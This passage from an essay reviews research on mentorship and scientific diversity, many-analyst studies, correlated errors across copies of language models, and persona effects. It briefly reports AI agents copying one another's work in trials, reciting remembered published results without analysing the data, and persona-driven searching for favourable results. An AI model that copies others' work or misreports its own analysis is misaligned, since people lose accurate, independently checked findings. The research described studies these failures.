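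Training under mentors with different expertise also seems to be a gamble. *A genealogical approach to academic success* (Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck, 2020) studied more than 95,000 scientists in mathematics and related parts of physics and chemistry. Those whose supervisors had different kinds of expertise were more likely to train many students later, but also more likely to train none. The researchers think that combining unrelated expertise often fails but occasionally leads to something truly new. That risk is bad for a student who wants a steady career, but it can be worth taking for a large group in search of ideas, as long as somebody can recognise the successes.

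### Leaving the mentor's topics

Students can also weaken a mentor's influence by working on a different subject. Woo and Shibayama (2026), in *Reproduction of Scientists*, linked 78,102 American PhD graduates to 17,010 mentors and used a language model to measure how far each dissertation's subject was from the mentor's earlier publications. Graduates whose dissertations were further from their mentors' work went on to cover a wider range of topics over their careers, so the early departure seems to have had a lasting effect. On average they also published fewer papers and left research slightly sooner. In fast-changing fields, however, they tended to have longer careers.

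A mentor's students as a group also covered a wider range of topics if their dissertations had moved further from the mentor's work, but only in groups of more than about four. In smaller groups, their combined range was narrower when they had moved further away. Woo and Shibayama suggest this is because the students who moved away had shorter careers, and a small group has few others to make up for the loss. These are all correlations, and an independent-minded student may choose a distant topic and keep exploring afterwards, whatever the mentor does.

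Leaving looks more attractive to those who hope for a prize. In *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020) analysed the records of 37,157 mentors and protégés in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics to find out whether outstanding mentors make their protégés more successful. The main difficulty was that talented students seek out talented mentors. So they formed groups of six mentors with nearly identical careers on 11 measures, including citations, number of students and the rank of their university. One mentor in each group would later win a scientific prize.

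Protégés who trained with a future prizewinner and graduated before the prize were 2.1 times as likely to win prizes themselves as protégés of the other mentors. The two groups found first jobs at similarly ranked universities, which suggests that they seemed equally promising at the start. For about ten years, the future winners' protégés even had weaker publication records. This is fairly good evidence that they gained something from their mentors. They may have learned a way of choosing and presenting research, as Ma and colleagues believe, but a prizewinning mentor can also help former students by recommending them.

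The protégés' gains do not seem to have come from taking on their mentor's topics. Protégés did best if they worked on different subjects from their mentor and wrote few of their papers with them. In the team's statistical model, the odds of winning a prize were 78 per cent lower for someone who wrote every paper with the mentor than for someone who wrote none with them. The matching is less help with this result, because it makes students of different mentors comparable but does not do the same for students who left their mentor's topics and students who stayed. The most original students may be the most likely to leave, and they might have won prizes on any topic.

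This can be consistent with the evidence that staying close brings early funding and more papers, because prizes go to very few people, often late in life. If most people who leave achieve little but a few achieve a great deal, the group will publish less on average and still win more of the prizes.

### When a leading scientist dies

In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) used the deaths of leading scientists to study how prominent people affect their fields. People rarely choose when such a death happens, whereas students choose their advisers and topics. The study covered 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at an average age of 61. It compared 3,076 small subfields in which these scientists had worked with 31,142 similar subfields whose leading scientist was still alive.

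After the scientist's death, the number of papers by former collaborators fell by 20.7 per cent relative to the comparison subfields, and the number by everyone else rose by 8.6 per cent. Collaborators had written only about a ninth of the papers, so within five years the increase had made up for the fall. The number of non-collaborators' papers that would rank in the top 1 per cent for citations rose by 38 per cent, while the number in the bottom quarter did not rise.

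Most of the new papers came from people who had published little or nothing in the subfield. They worked on its central topics but drew on other literature, and the growth came entirely from papers that cited no earlier work in the subfield. The subfield changed direction largely because people with a different background had arrived, though they generally did not overturn what its researchers had believed. Adding more copies of the same model to a project brings in no such outsiders.

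Choice is much less of a problem here than in the studies of advisers. The two sets of subfields had developed in the same way until the deaths, and the main results held for both sudden deaths and deaths after a long illness. But the study is only indirect evidence about training, because a scientist's collaborators include colleagues as well as former students. The collaborators may also have published less because they had lost a partner or a source of money, without any change in their ideas.

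The dead scientists had rarely been in a position to shut rivals out. In their last five years, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that judge grant applications to the main American funder of medical research, and only three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders had stayed away because they did not want to challenge a famous scientist. Consistent with this, most of the newcomers entered subfields that had lost an especially eminent one. A death did not always open a subfield to outsiders, and there is some evidence that fewer came in where the remaining researchers often worked together or relied on a narrow set of ideas and techniques.

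## Many analysts given the same data: human teams and copies of one model

In a many-analyst study, each team decides for itself how to analyse the same data. Copies of a language model can do the same task. Human teams differ in education, experience and opinions, whereas the copies have all had the same training. If people disagree mainly because their training differs, the copies should mostly agree.

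### Human teams

In the best-known study of this kind, published in 2018, Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues asked 29 teams whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to players with darker skin. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) reports that 20 teams found significant evidence of bias and 9 did not. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) reports that the estimates ranged from 11 per cent lower odds of a red card for darker-skinned players to almost triple the odds.

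Two larger studies followed. In 2022, 73 teams tested whether immigration reduces public support for welfare programmes, and disagreed even about the direction of the effect. In 2024, 164 finance teams tested six hypotheses about how well a market works. Their estimates varied by about as much as the statistical uncertainty in a single team's estimate. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) puts the work at 343 researchers and about 27 years of labour.

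Some of this disagreement may come from vague questions. Auspurg and Brüderl (2021), in *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?*, argue that an unclear research question was the main reason for the spread in the red-card results. Two teams could both be right and still report different numbers if, for example, one asked whether darker-skinned players get more red cards overall and the other asked whether they get more than lighter-skinned players in the same position.

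The teams' backgrounds explained little of the variation in their results. In the immigration study, Balaji and colleagues note, 95.2 per cent of the variation remained unexplained after the researchers had considered every factor they could identify. If most disagreement among people has no visible link to their backgrounds, analysts with identical backgrounds might also disagree a good deal.

### Whether opinions explain the spread

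Nate Breznau, one of the immigration study's organisers, later reanalysed its data with the economist George Borjas and found that the researchers' background did matter. Before the analysis began, the researchers had said whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. In *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) used these answers to classify 31 of 71 teams as pro-immigration and 9 as anti-immigration. The pro-immigration teams tended to find that immigration raises support for welfare, while the anti-immigration teams tended to find that it lowers support.

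The average estimates of the two groups differed by only 0.033 in the raw data. After adjustment for the teams' academic disciplines, skills, experience and size, the gap was 0.085, and a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1 per cent of the time. Five decisions accounted for about two thirds of the adjusted gap, including whether to measure immigration by the number of foreign-born residents or by annual net migration. When other participants reviewed the designs without knowing which teams had made them, they gave lower average marks to both opinionated groups than to the moderates.

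Katrin Auspurg and Josef Brüderl reanalysed the data and disagreed. In *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings* (2026), they say that a coding error effectively removed 80 estimates from four teams whose results contradicted the theory. A blog post, *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, explains that the adjustment for discipline compares teams in the same category. Each of these four teams was alone in its category, so their estimates could not affect the estimated influence of opinion. When Auspurg and Brüderl corrected the error, the influence was no longer statistically significant. It also disappeared when they measured the outcome and weighted the estimates as Breznau's earlier paper had done.

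Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, reply that there was no coding error and that nothing in the comment requires a correction. In a preprint of the reply, they add that their critics have checked more than ten studies and found every one fragile. That could mean the critics are biased or that they choose doubtful studies to check, but it doesn't settle what to do about the four teams.

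Borjas and Breznau ran 883 versions of the analysis and found an effect of opinion in 88 per cent of them, using a lenient threshold for significance. Auspurg and Brüderl ran 84, and according to the blog post, 81 of them showed no significant effect. Researchers with the same data again reached opposite conclusions, this time partly because they disagreed about which versions were worth running.

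The critics seem to have the better case. The raw gap is small, the larger gap depends on how the analysis adjusts for discipline, and four of the 71 teams are enough to overturn the result. Even if Borjas and Breznau are right, opinions explain little of the overall disagreement. In their main analysis, opinion, discipline, skill, experience and team size together accounted for only about 7 per cent of the variation in estimates.

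### How far copies disagree

Gao and Xiao repeated the finance study with AI. They ran 150 agents in Claude Code, a program that lets a model write and run code by itself. A hundred agents were copies of the model Claude Sonnet 4.6, and fifty were copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent tested six hypotheses about how trading in a large American share fund had changed between 2015 and 2024, using about 7 billion rows of data. The researchers kept the agents apart because in trial runs some had found and copied the others' work. The experiment cost $1,558 and took about 25 hours.

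The agents analyzed the data in different ways. For each quantity, the table shows their median estimate of the yearly change, the width of the range containing the middle half of the estimates, and the choice that explained the most variation. In three cases, that choice explained only about a fifth of the variation or less.

| Quantity | Median change per year | Width of middle half (points) | Main choice | Variation it explained |
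|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | −0.06% | 2.43 | Keeping or ignoring plus and minus signs | 17% |
| Gap between buying and selling prices | −6.21% | 0.43 | Logarithms or raw values | 88% |
| Dealers' earnings per trade | 4.75% | 5.28 | How to weight trades | 14% |
| Volume of trading | 5.84% | 10.69 | Dollars or shares | 95% |
| Volatility | 3.08% | 0.54 | Logarithms or raw values | 21% |
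| Effect of a trade on the price | −10.31% | 10.34 | Which measure to use | 62% |

For four of the six quantities, the range containing the middle half of the agents' estimates was more than three times as wide as a typical agent's own standard error. The human teams had different data, and standard errors depend on the data, so this larger relative spread doesn't necessarily mean that the agents disagreed more than the teams did. A safer conclusion is that the agents disagreed substantially, and for much the same kinds of reasons as people do.

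The agents disagreed about trading volume mostly because they measured it in different ways. Agents that measured volume in dollars found that it rose by 6.1 per cent a year, while those that counted shares found that it fell by 4.6 per cent. The 10.7-point difference is as wide as the middle half of all the agents' estimates. Among agents that made the same choice, the middle half was no more than 0.25 points wide, so the 150 agents gave, in effect, two answers. Both can be right, because the fund's price rose over the decade and fewer shares could change hands for more money. Averaging the two answers would therefore not give a better estimate of either measure.

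Much of the spread in this experiment came from differences between the two models, but copies of a single model can disagree too. Balaji and colleagues studied 204 red-card analyses by copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 19 by human teams. They found 17 choices that at least a quarter of the analyses faced and that divided them substantially. Among the copies, the best predictor of whether an analysis found bias was how it calculated its standard errors, a technical step that few readers would notice.

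Copies may still reach a narrower range of conclusions than people. Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, gave the red-card question to copies of another model, GPT-5.2-Codex, and had each score its conclusion from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). Three data scientists read the 29 human reports and scored them on the same scale. Scores were above 50 for 86 per cent of the copies' analyses and 76 per cent of the human ones. But the copies' scores formed two tight clusters, around 70 and 40, while the human scores were spread more evenly.

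This comparison is rough. The researchers altered the task from run to run, sometimes renaming the data columns and sometimes telling the agent the answer in advance. Such hints could have created two clusters, although Rewolinski and colleagues checked that the scores had similar distributions under every alteration. The difference in scoring may matter more. Each agent chose a single number for its own conclusion, and many may have picked a round one, whereas each human score was an average of three readers' opinions, which would tend to fill in the gaps between clusters. Having the same three people score the agents' reports would make the comparison fairer.

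Copies also seem to disagree most where people do. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) compared repeated AI reanalyses of published studies with reanalyses by human researchers. The AI's estimates generally covered a wider range on studies where the human estimates did too. This suggests that some questions leave more room for choice than others, whether people or AI answer them. Even copies with identical training can disagree when a question has several reasonable answers.

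### Models and personas

Copies of one model disagree less when the model tends to use one method. In Gao and Xiao's study, 87 per cent of Sonnet agents measured market efficiency by autocorrelation, which is how well one price change predicts the next, while all fifty Opus agents used the variance ratio. A company running only Opus would have seen no disagreement about the measure, and might have concluded that there was only one reasonable choice.

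The same thing happened when Gao and Xiao gave the task to 35 agents running OpenAI's Codex models. Of these, 34 counted volume in shares. The middle half of their volume estimates spanned 1.7 points, compared with 10.7 for the Claude agents. Gao and Xiao also describe a study in which 158 GPT instances did the finance teams' task and concentrated on a few methods. Albert Menkveld, who had led the human study, was a co-author.

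Bertran and colleagues varied the model and the persona separately, running almost 5,000 analyses with four models, five personas and three datasets. The datasets were the red-card data, a trial of AI tools for programmers, and a survey on television news and political views. Every agent had to estimate the same precisely defined quantity, so their disagreements could not come from vagueness about the target, as those of the human red-card teams might have. The results still varied widely. In the television data, even analyses that passed a quality check gave estimates ranging from negative to positive.

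The personas ranged from a sceptic who expected the hypothesis to be false to an analyst told to find as much support for it as possible. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis was higher with that analyst than with the sceptic, by 34 percentage points in the television data and 66 points in the programming data. Changing the model also made a substantial difference in the red-card and programming data, but much less in the television data. Bertran and colleagues do not give a single figure for the model's effect, so it is hard to say whether the persona or the model mattered more overall.

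Most of the personas' effect came from the orders to search for support. These told the agent to try many versions of the analysis and present the most favourable one. Agents that merely expected the hypothesis to be true or false differed only modestly, which fits the weak evidence that human teams' opinions affect their results. The large gap shows that copies will follow different instructions, and it is much less clear that a persona gives a copy different judgment. (Personas outside data analysis are a separate matter.)

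### Reviewing and imitating one another

Gao and Xiao's agents received written reviews from other AI agents after their first analysis and could then revise their work. Many did, and 42 per cent switched to a different measure, but the spread of estimates hardly changed. Agents were no more likely to move towards the middle of the group than away from it.

The agents then read the five highest-rated reports. Where they converged on one type of measure, the spread among those using it fell by 80 to 99 per cent. On market efficiency, 71 per cent of the agents that had used autocorrelation switched to the variance ratio, which the top reports used. On volume, 87 per cent of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, while 68 per cent of those that had used shares switched to dollars. A good argument is unlikely to have persuaded both groups to swap. Gao and Xiao conclude that the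 agents were imitating the reports rather than working out which method was better.

When a company lets copies read one another's work, their agreement may look like confirmation when they have only copied the same example. Peer review didn't reduce the spread, but this doesn't show that copies are bad at finding mistakes. Measuring volume in dollars is not a mistake, so a reviewer had nothing to correct.

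Gao and Xiao's main project was a system of agents that lists the reasonable ways to redo a published study, runs them all and counts how many support the original conclusion. In tests on ten papers, agents that reviewed the code found five errors serious enough to stop the work and about 40 other major problems. For example, a reviewing agent noticed before any human did that another agent had called an invalid procedure a randomisation test. Agents can therefore catch at least some of each other's errors. The count excludes errors that both the writer and the reviewer missed, which are the ones that matter most if copies think alike.

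Bertran and colleagues' quality check raises the same concern, because their auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was also one of the four models it judged. With neutral instructions, it rejected 5 per cent of Sonnet's analyses and between 19 and 29 per cent of each other model's. Sonnet may have done better work, or the auditor may have accepted habits it shared. Human experts could find out which by judging a sample of the same analyses.

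In fewer than 1 per cent of analyses, the agent reported support for the hypothesis when its own estimate pointed the other way, or the reverse. The auditor did not reliably catch these errors, so the researchers wrote a simple rule that compared the sign of each estimate with the prediction and did not depend on a language model's reading of the report.

A reviewer also needs to know what the analyst did. Balaji and colleagues found that AI agents' written reports revealed about 64 per cent of the decisions in their code, and human teams' reports about 53 per cent. A copy that reads only another copy's report may therefore miss an error in a decision the report omits. Reading the code would help with this, but not with errors the reviewer would also have made.

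### Why spread is not independence

Suppose each analyst's estimate equals the true value plus an error shared by all the analysts and an error unique to that analyst. Subtracting one estimate from another cancels the shared error. The analysts' disagreement therefore depends only on their individual errors and doesn't indicate how large the shared error is.

The earlier formula for averaging makes this exact. If each judge's errors have variance s² and any two judges' errors have a correlation of r, the variance among the judges' answers to one question is, on average,

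expected variance among answers = s²(1 − r).

The spread of the answers does not include the shared part, rs². Suppose a thousand analysts' answers have a standard deviation of 10, so s²(1 − r) is 100. If r is 0, then s² is 100, and the average of the answers will typically miss the truth by only about 0.3. If r is 0.9, then s² is 1,000 and the shared part is 900, so the average will typically miss by about 30. The answers vary equally in both cases, so nobody could tell which case they were in from the answers to this one question without knowing the truth.

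Analysts can share an error because they all leave out the same option. All 150 of Gao and Xiao's agents estimated yearly change by fitting a trend line. None calculated relative changes from one period to the next, although 58 per cent of the human finance teams had done so. Five human teams chosen at random would include at least one that used this method about 99 per cent of the time. The agents varied in many other ways, and a reader could not have told from their results that a common method was missing.

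The omission may not have been an error. Gao and Xiao point out that the agents' instructions asked for an average change per year, which suggests a trend line. The human teams that used relative changes also got widely scattered results, so avoiding the method may have been sensible. Rewording the instructions and running the agents again would show whether the models avoid the method even when the instructions don't suggest a trend line.

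In another case, an omission clearly changed the conclusion. Gao and Xiao had an OpenAI model repeat their assessment of the ten papers. In one paper, the groups being compared had already been diverging before the event it studied. The first set of agents corrected for this and found that the published conclusion held in 10 per cent of the versions they ran. The OpenAI model never proposed the correction, and the conclusion held in 46 per cent of its versions. Across all ten papers, the two sets of agents agreed on only 221 of the 334 options that the researchers could match. Comparing two models can therefore reveal an omission that one model's results do not show. More copies of the OpenAI model might also have found the correction, but they might all have missed it.

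The red-card studies are less helpful. Bertran and colleagues warn that their agents may have "shared blind spots inherited from training data", and in their early trials some agents repeated the published red-card results from memory without analysing the data. A remembered answer could bias every copy in the same direction. When Balaji and colleagues added 19 human analyses to the 204 by copies, their map of the choices changed fairly little. This suggests that people and copies face many of the same decisions, though 19 analyses out of 223 could hardly have changed the map much. Counting the human teams' choices that no copy made would be more informative.

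Measuring shared errors requires data with a known right answer. Rewolinski and colleagues came close to this by shuffling every column in 11 datasets, which destroyed any real relationship between the columns. Some agents still reported a strong relationship, either because they had misunderstood statistical significance or because they had tried several tests and relied on the most impressive result. The researchers also asked a supervising agent to read an analysis and estimate how many of 100 repeated analyses would reach a more positive conclusion. On the shuffled data, its estimates had a correlation of only 0.18 with the true figures, so it was poor at recognising an unusual answer.

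These tests had no human comparison and did not measure whether copies fell for the same false patterns more often than different analysts would. A better experiment would use datasets that contain a known effect and a trap, such as a variable that seems worth adjusting for but hides the effect when adjusted for. Researchers could give these datasets to copies of one model, a mixture of models and human teams, and count how often two members of the same group fall into the same trap.

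## Copies of one model given different roles and memories

Researchers can separate copies of a model more thoroughly than adoption separates twins, because they decide exactly which instructions and memories each copy gets. They can also run the same copy many times, with different instructions and memories each time. Most of these experiments have measured how copies talk, what opinions they express or what they choose to do, while fewer have measured whether the copies make different mistakes.

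### How often models give the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 language models. On one leaderboard, which ranks models by their answers to a standard set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. For the Bingham twins, whose matching exam papers led to an accusation of cheating, the figure was at least 83 per cent.

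The two figures are not strictly comparable. The 60 per cent is an average over many pairs of models, whereas the sisters are a single pair who became known because their answers matched. The questions also differed, and agreement depends on how many wrong options each question has and how tempting they are. Some pairs of models agree more than the sisters did. Kim and colleagues found 97 per cent agreement between two closely related Llama models, and over 99 per cent between two models with no publicly known connection, one from Google and one from the company Writer.

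More accurate models also tended to share more of their mistakes, so the average may have risen since. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

All of these are different models. No 2026 study seems to report how often exact copies make the same errors, but data in Ding (2026), *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, allow a rough estimate. Ding analysed 265,000 answers collected by people on a graduate computer science course, who asked models each question 50 times. On hard science questions with four options, 89 per cent of GPT-4.1's answers to a typical question were the same.

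Suppose that 89 per cent of copies choose the same wrong answer. If the other 11 per cent are also wrong and split evenly between the two remaining wrong options, two copies will agree 80 per cent of the time (0.89² + 2 × 0.055²). If the other 11 per cent are right instead, any two wrong copies will always agree. Two wrong copies would therefore agree 80 to 100 per cent of the time, close to the Binghams' range of 83 to 100. The true figure may be lower, because the 89 per cent includes questions that GPT-4.1 got right, and it was somewhat more consistent on those. GPT-4.1 is also an old model now.

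Ding found that agreement among a model's answers was a poor sign that they were correct. When at least 80 per cent of GPT-4.1's answers to a science question matched, the majority answer was wrong 48 per cent of the time. A preference for certain positions in the list of options explains part of this consistency, but not all of it. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) presented questions eight times with the options reordered, and each of twelve models still gave the same wrong answer every time on 12 to 27 per cent of the questions.

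A different model can sometimes be a better check than another copy of the same model. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) found that the small model Qwen2.5-7B's agreement with two larger models from other families predicted its errors better than 100 of its own answers did. The advantage varied across five models and was absent for one of them.

### Why copies err together

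Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured how strongly copies of a model tend to get the same questions wrong. They tested four small models on questions about common misconceptions, each with one right and one wrong option. Two wrong answers to such a question always match, so the team calculated the correlation between errors instead of how often wrong answers matched. The correlation averaged 0.68 between copies of one model and 0.40 between different models. The Binghams' errors had a correlation of at least 0.88.

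The correlation between copies has a simple source. Let *p* be the probability that a copy gets a particular question wrong. The software draws each copy's answer separately, so if two copies have the same context, the probability that both are wrong is p². Averaging over all the questions gives

error correlation = variance of p / [mean of p × (1 − mean of p)].

The correlation is 0 if *p* is the same for every question, and 1 if every *p* is either 0 or 1. Suppose a model gets 30 per cent of questions wrong and the correlation is 0.68. This could happen if every copy is wrong on about 17 per cent of the questions, has an even chance of being right on another 27 per cent, and is right on the rest. A vote among a thousand copies would then do no better than one copy, because it would still get the 17 per cent and half of the 27 per cent wrong.

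Adding copies did not help in Begin's simulated betting markets either. Groups of 5 to 40 copies were right 66.0 to 69.6 per cent of the time, compared with 70.2 per cent for a single copy.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, using cases where a model's majority answer was wrong. They simulated copies that answered independently but had the model's usual preferences on each question. For five models with downloadable weights, the simulation reproduced nearly all of the agreement. For Ding's GPT-4.1 data, it reproduced 81 to 93 per cent on the science questions but only 59 to 78 per cent on competition maths. When they let the preferences vary from run to run, this more than made up the shortfall. Such variation is plausible because the people who collected the data had written their own prompts.

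A company that wants exact copies to make different mistakes therefore has to change the answers they tend to give on particular questions. Raising the temperature is a crude way to do this. Begin and colleagues found that raising it from 0.3 to 1.0 lowered the correlation from 0.85 to 0.54 with little loss of accuracy. At 1.5 the correlation fell to 0.21, but accuracy dropped from about 69 to 62 per cent.

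How alike copies are also depends partly on how the developer trained them. Preference optimisation is a kind of fine-tuning that teaches a model to favour the sort of answers raters preferred. In one family of models, it raised the correlation between copies from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger one.

*Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) compared models with human readers by measuring how far two sets of responses agreed beyond a baseline. Agreement was 0.27 when GPT-5.4 answered the same prompt twice and 0.24 when a human reader responded twice. It was 0.20 between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5, a rival company's model, but only 0.04 between two different readers. By this measure, two copies of GPT-5.4 agree about as much as one person asked twice, and the two rival models agree much more than two people do. The study measured general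 agreement, not shared mistakes.

### Metaphors about time

Open questions have no wrong answers, so they test whether copies have different ideas. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,250 metaphors about time, 50 from each of 25 different models, and plotted them by similarity of meaning. The metaphors formed two clusters, a large one in which time was a river and a smaller one in which it was a weaver. This result therefore concerns how alike different models are.

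The paper also tested how similar a single model's repeated answers are, using 100 open questions. On its similarity scale, answers to unrelated questions score 0.1 to 0.2. In 79 per cent of cases, one model's 50 answers to the same question had an average similarity above 0.8.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, disputed the two clusters, finding instead one very popular idea and many rare ones. They collected 750 new metaphors from 15 models and examined replies that Jiang's team had shared with them. Rivers appeared in 80.5 per cent of the new replies and 90.2 per cent of the shared ones, while weaving appeared in only 13.6 and 3.3 per cent.

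Schaeffer and colleagues also found that when two replies to one question expressed different ideas, they still scored above 0.8 in 20 to 32 per cent of cases. Jiang's pairs scored that high two to three times as often, so some of their similarity is real. Neither team compared the models' replies with people's, and people have also likened time to a river since antiquity.

When Schaeffer's team told the models to be a poet known for startling imagery, the replies became much more varied by measures based on similarity of meaning, but the variety of ideas increased less. Among replies that expressed a clear idea, the share with the most common one fell from 48 to about 35 per cent. But the effective number of ideas, which counts common ideas more heavily than rare ones, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a rise that could be due to chance.

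### How much a persona changes opinions and manner

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, invented 1,144 people by combining 26 attributes, such as age, country, politics and hobbies. Eight models played each of them while filling in a personality questionnaire, judging 131 moral scenarios and introducing themselves. The team compared the questionnaire answers with those of 2,058 real Americans, treating each person or persona as a point in a space with one dimension for each of the 44 questions. It used three measures:

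- *Coverage* is how much of the human range the personas reach. The team drew a sphere around each real person, large enough to reach some of that person's nearest human neighbours, and counted the share of spheres that contained a persona.
- *Uniformity* is how evenly the personas are spread. It equals a / (a + b), where *a* is the total distance from randomly placed points to the nearest persona and *b* is the total distance from an equal number of personas to their nearest neighbours. Randomly scattered personas score about 0.5, and tight clumps score close to 1.
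- *Complexity* is roughly how many independent ways the answers vary around a typical point.

| Answers from | Coverage | Uniformity | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 0.69 | 5.3 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 |

The two worst performers on personality were built for role-play. CoSER-Llama-8B gave the neutral answer 84 per cent of the time, so its personas differed little. MiniMax-M2-Her's personas varied widely, but almost entirely outside the human range. Qwen3-4B did worst on the moral scenarios, with all of its personas giving the same answer to 17 of the 131 scenarios. Using more personas did not help, and neither did fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on fictional characters, the method used to make CoSER-Llama-8B.

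The design may explain some of the clumping, because the profiles set each personality trait to low, neutral or high. But Qwen3-32B's answers still formed separate clusters when it played profiles of the real Americans. The models that followed their profiles most faithfully also exaggerated them. In Qwen3-32B, personas with high and low settings of a trait differed by more than 13 standard deviations, whereas a difference of two would be huge between groups of people. The study included none of the leading commercial models.

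A persona also affects ideas less than the model does. *Reach Into The CHOIR* (2026) used the concepts in a set of answers to identify the model and the persona behind them. It identified the model correctly 88 per cent of the time and the persona 10 per cent. With the model held fixed, it picked the right persona out of five 32 per cent of the time, compared with the 20 per cent expected from guessing.

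### Whether personas change the mistakes

In *Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction*, Upravitelev, Solopova and colleagues (2026) had three models each play 31 personas. They gave each persona a story and asked which of two other stories was more like it. Eighteen personas were practitioners with a particular way of reading, such as a psychoanalyst or a postcolonial critic. The other thirteen were lay people, including a taxi driver and a pirate.

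The practitioners were right slightly less often than the lay people (71.0 against 71.7 per cent), but their errors were less correlated with each other (0.39 against 0.46). Two practitioners were both wrong on 16 per cent of the questions, compared with the roughly 8 per cent expected if their errors had been unrelated.

The personas' errors differed enough for voting to help a little. A vote among all 31 personas beat the average persona by 5.2 percentage points on one model, 3.8 on another and 2.6 on the third. Pooling the votes from all three models gave 75.8 per cent, only 1.3 points more than the best model's personas achieved on their own. The best eight personas reached 82 per cent on the questions used to choose them, but only 70.5 per cent on new ones.

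Voting among copies without personas might also have improved accuracy, by cancelling random variation. Begin and colleagues checked for this by comparing copies with and without personas. Giving ten copies different roles, such as a sceptic or a domain expert, lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.60 to 0.44. Accuracy rose from 70.4 to 73.2 per cent, a difference within the margin of error.

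*More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) found that the choice of role matters. In the study, copies of one model acted as an advocate, a sceptic and a domain expert to check whether evidence supported a claim. The table gives the error correlations from all three studies and the maximum number of independent judges that equally similar copies could match, however many copies are used. The tasks differ, so only figures from the same study are directly comparable.

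| Study | Pairs compared | Error correlation | Most independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begin and colleagues | Copies with the same role | 0.60 | 1.7 |
| Begin and colleagues | Copies with different roles | 0.44 | 2.3 |
| Upravitelev and colleagues | Lay people | 0.46 | 2.2 |
| Upravitelev and colleagues | Practitioners | 0.39 | 2.6 |
| *More Debate, Same Evidence* | Advocate and domain expert | 0.86 | 1.2 |
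| *More Debate, Same Evidence* | Sceptic and domain expert | 0.65 | 1.6 |
| *More Debate, Same Evidence* | Sceptic and advocate | 0.52 | 1.9 |

The advocate and the domain expert were nearly interchangeable, perhaps because calling a copy an expert gives it no new knowledge. The sceptic differed, but a sceptic may just reject more claims of every kind. It would then catch some false claims the others accept and wrongly reject some true ones, without understanding the evidence any better.

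A comparison of different models in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Adding a second model helped most when one of the pair was reluctant to give verdicts and the other was decisive. Choosing the second model from a different family did not reduce the number of errors the two shared.

Studies of mathematics disagree about whether giving copies varied instructions helps. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) had copies check proofs and found that twelve different prompts worked better than the best single prompt used twelve times. Merging all twelve into one long prompt removed the benefit. But *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) told copies to solve competition problems in different ways, such as trying small cases first or working backwards, and concluded that this did not help.

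Both results could be right. Checkers told to look for different faults can each find some that the others weren't looking for. Solvers all need the same answer, though, and a model that lacks a key idea may lack it whichever way it starts. If so, it would be better to assign each checker different faults than to give them all the same job and different personalities.

### Ten agents that began the same

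*Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality Through Social Interactions in LLM-Based Communities* (Takata, Masumori and Ikegami, 2024) tested whether copies would grow apart without personas. Ten copies of Llama 2, a small model from 2023, started on an empty grid with no personality or memories, and differed only in their names and positions. At each of 100 steps, a copy could send messages to others nearby, update a short summary of its situation, and move.

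At the start, nine of the ten copies came out as the same type on a popular personality test, and eight gave identical answers to all 93 questions. By the end, the copies were spread across five types. This is weak evidence of lasting personalities, because several of the initial scores were close to the dividing line between types and the simulation apparently ran only once. But it shows that different memories can lead copies with identical weights to give different answers.

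The experiment also produced mistakes that the team was not testing for. The copies began to mention things that did not exist on the grid. These inventions spread among copies that were close enough to talk, so different groups came to hold different false beliefs. One group mentioned caves and hills, while another mentioned treasure and trees.

### Transplanting a memory

*Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (Alisch, Murthy and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger society of fifty agents. Each agent had a fixed persona, wrote its own notes and could contact the others over three simulated social networks. The team ran the society ten times from the same starting point, so each agent had ten histories that differed only through chance and timing.

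The societies as a whole were similar from run to run, but most individual relationships were not. Of the 544 pairs that formed a lasting partnership in at least one run, only 23 did so in four or more, though that was still about twice as many as expected from how sociable each agent was. Like Freund's mice, the agents shared a starting point but had different histories.

To separate the effect of memory from that of persona, the team transplanted each in turn:

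1. The software regularly saved every agent's persona, notes and conversation history.
2. The team added an agent with a strongly authoritarian persona to one society. This agent was the donor.
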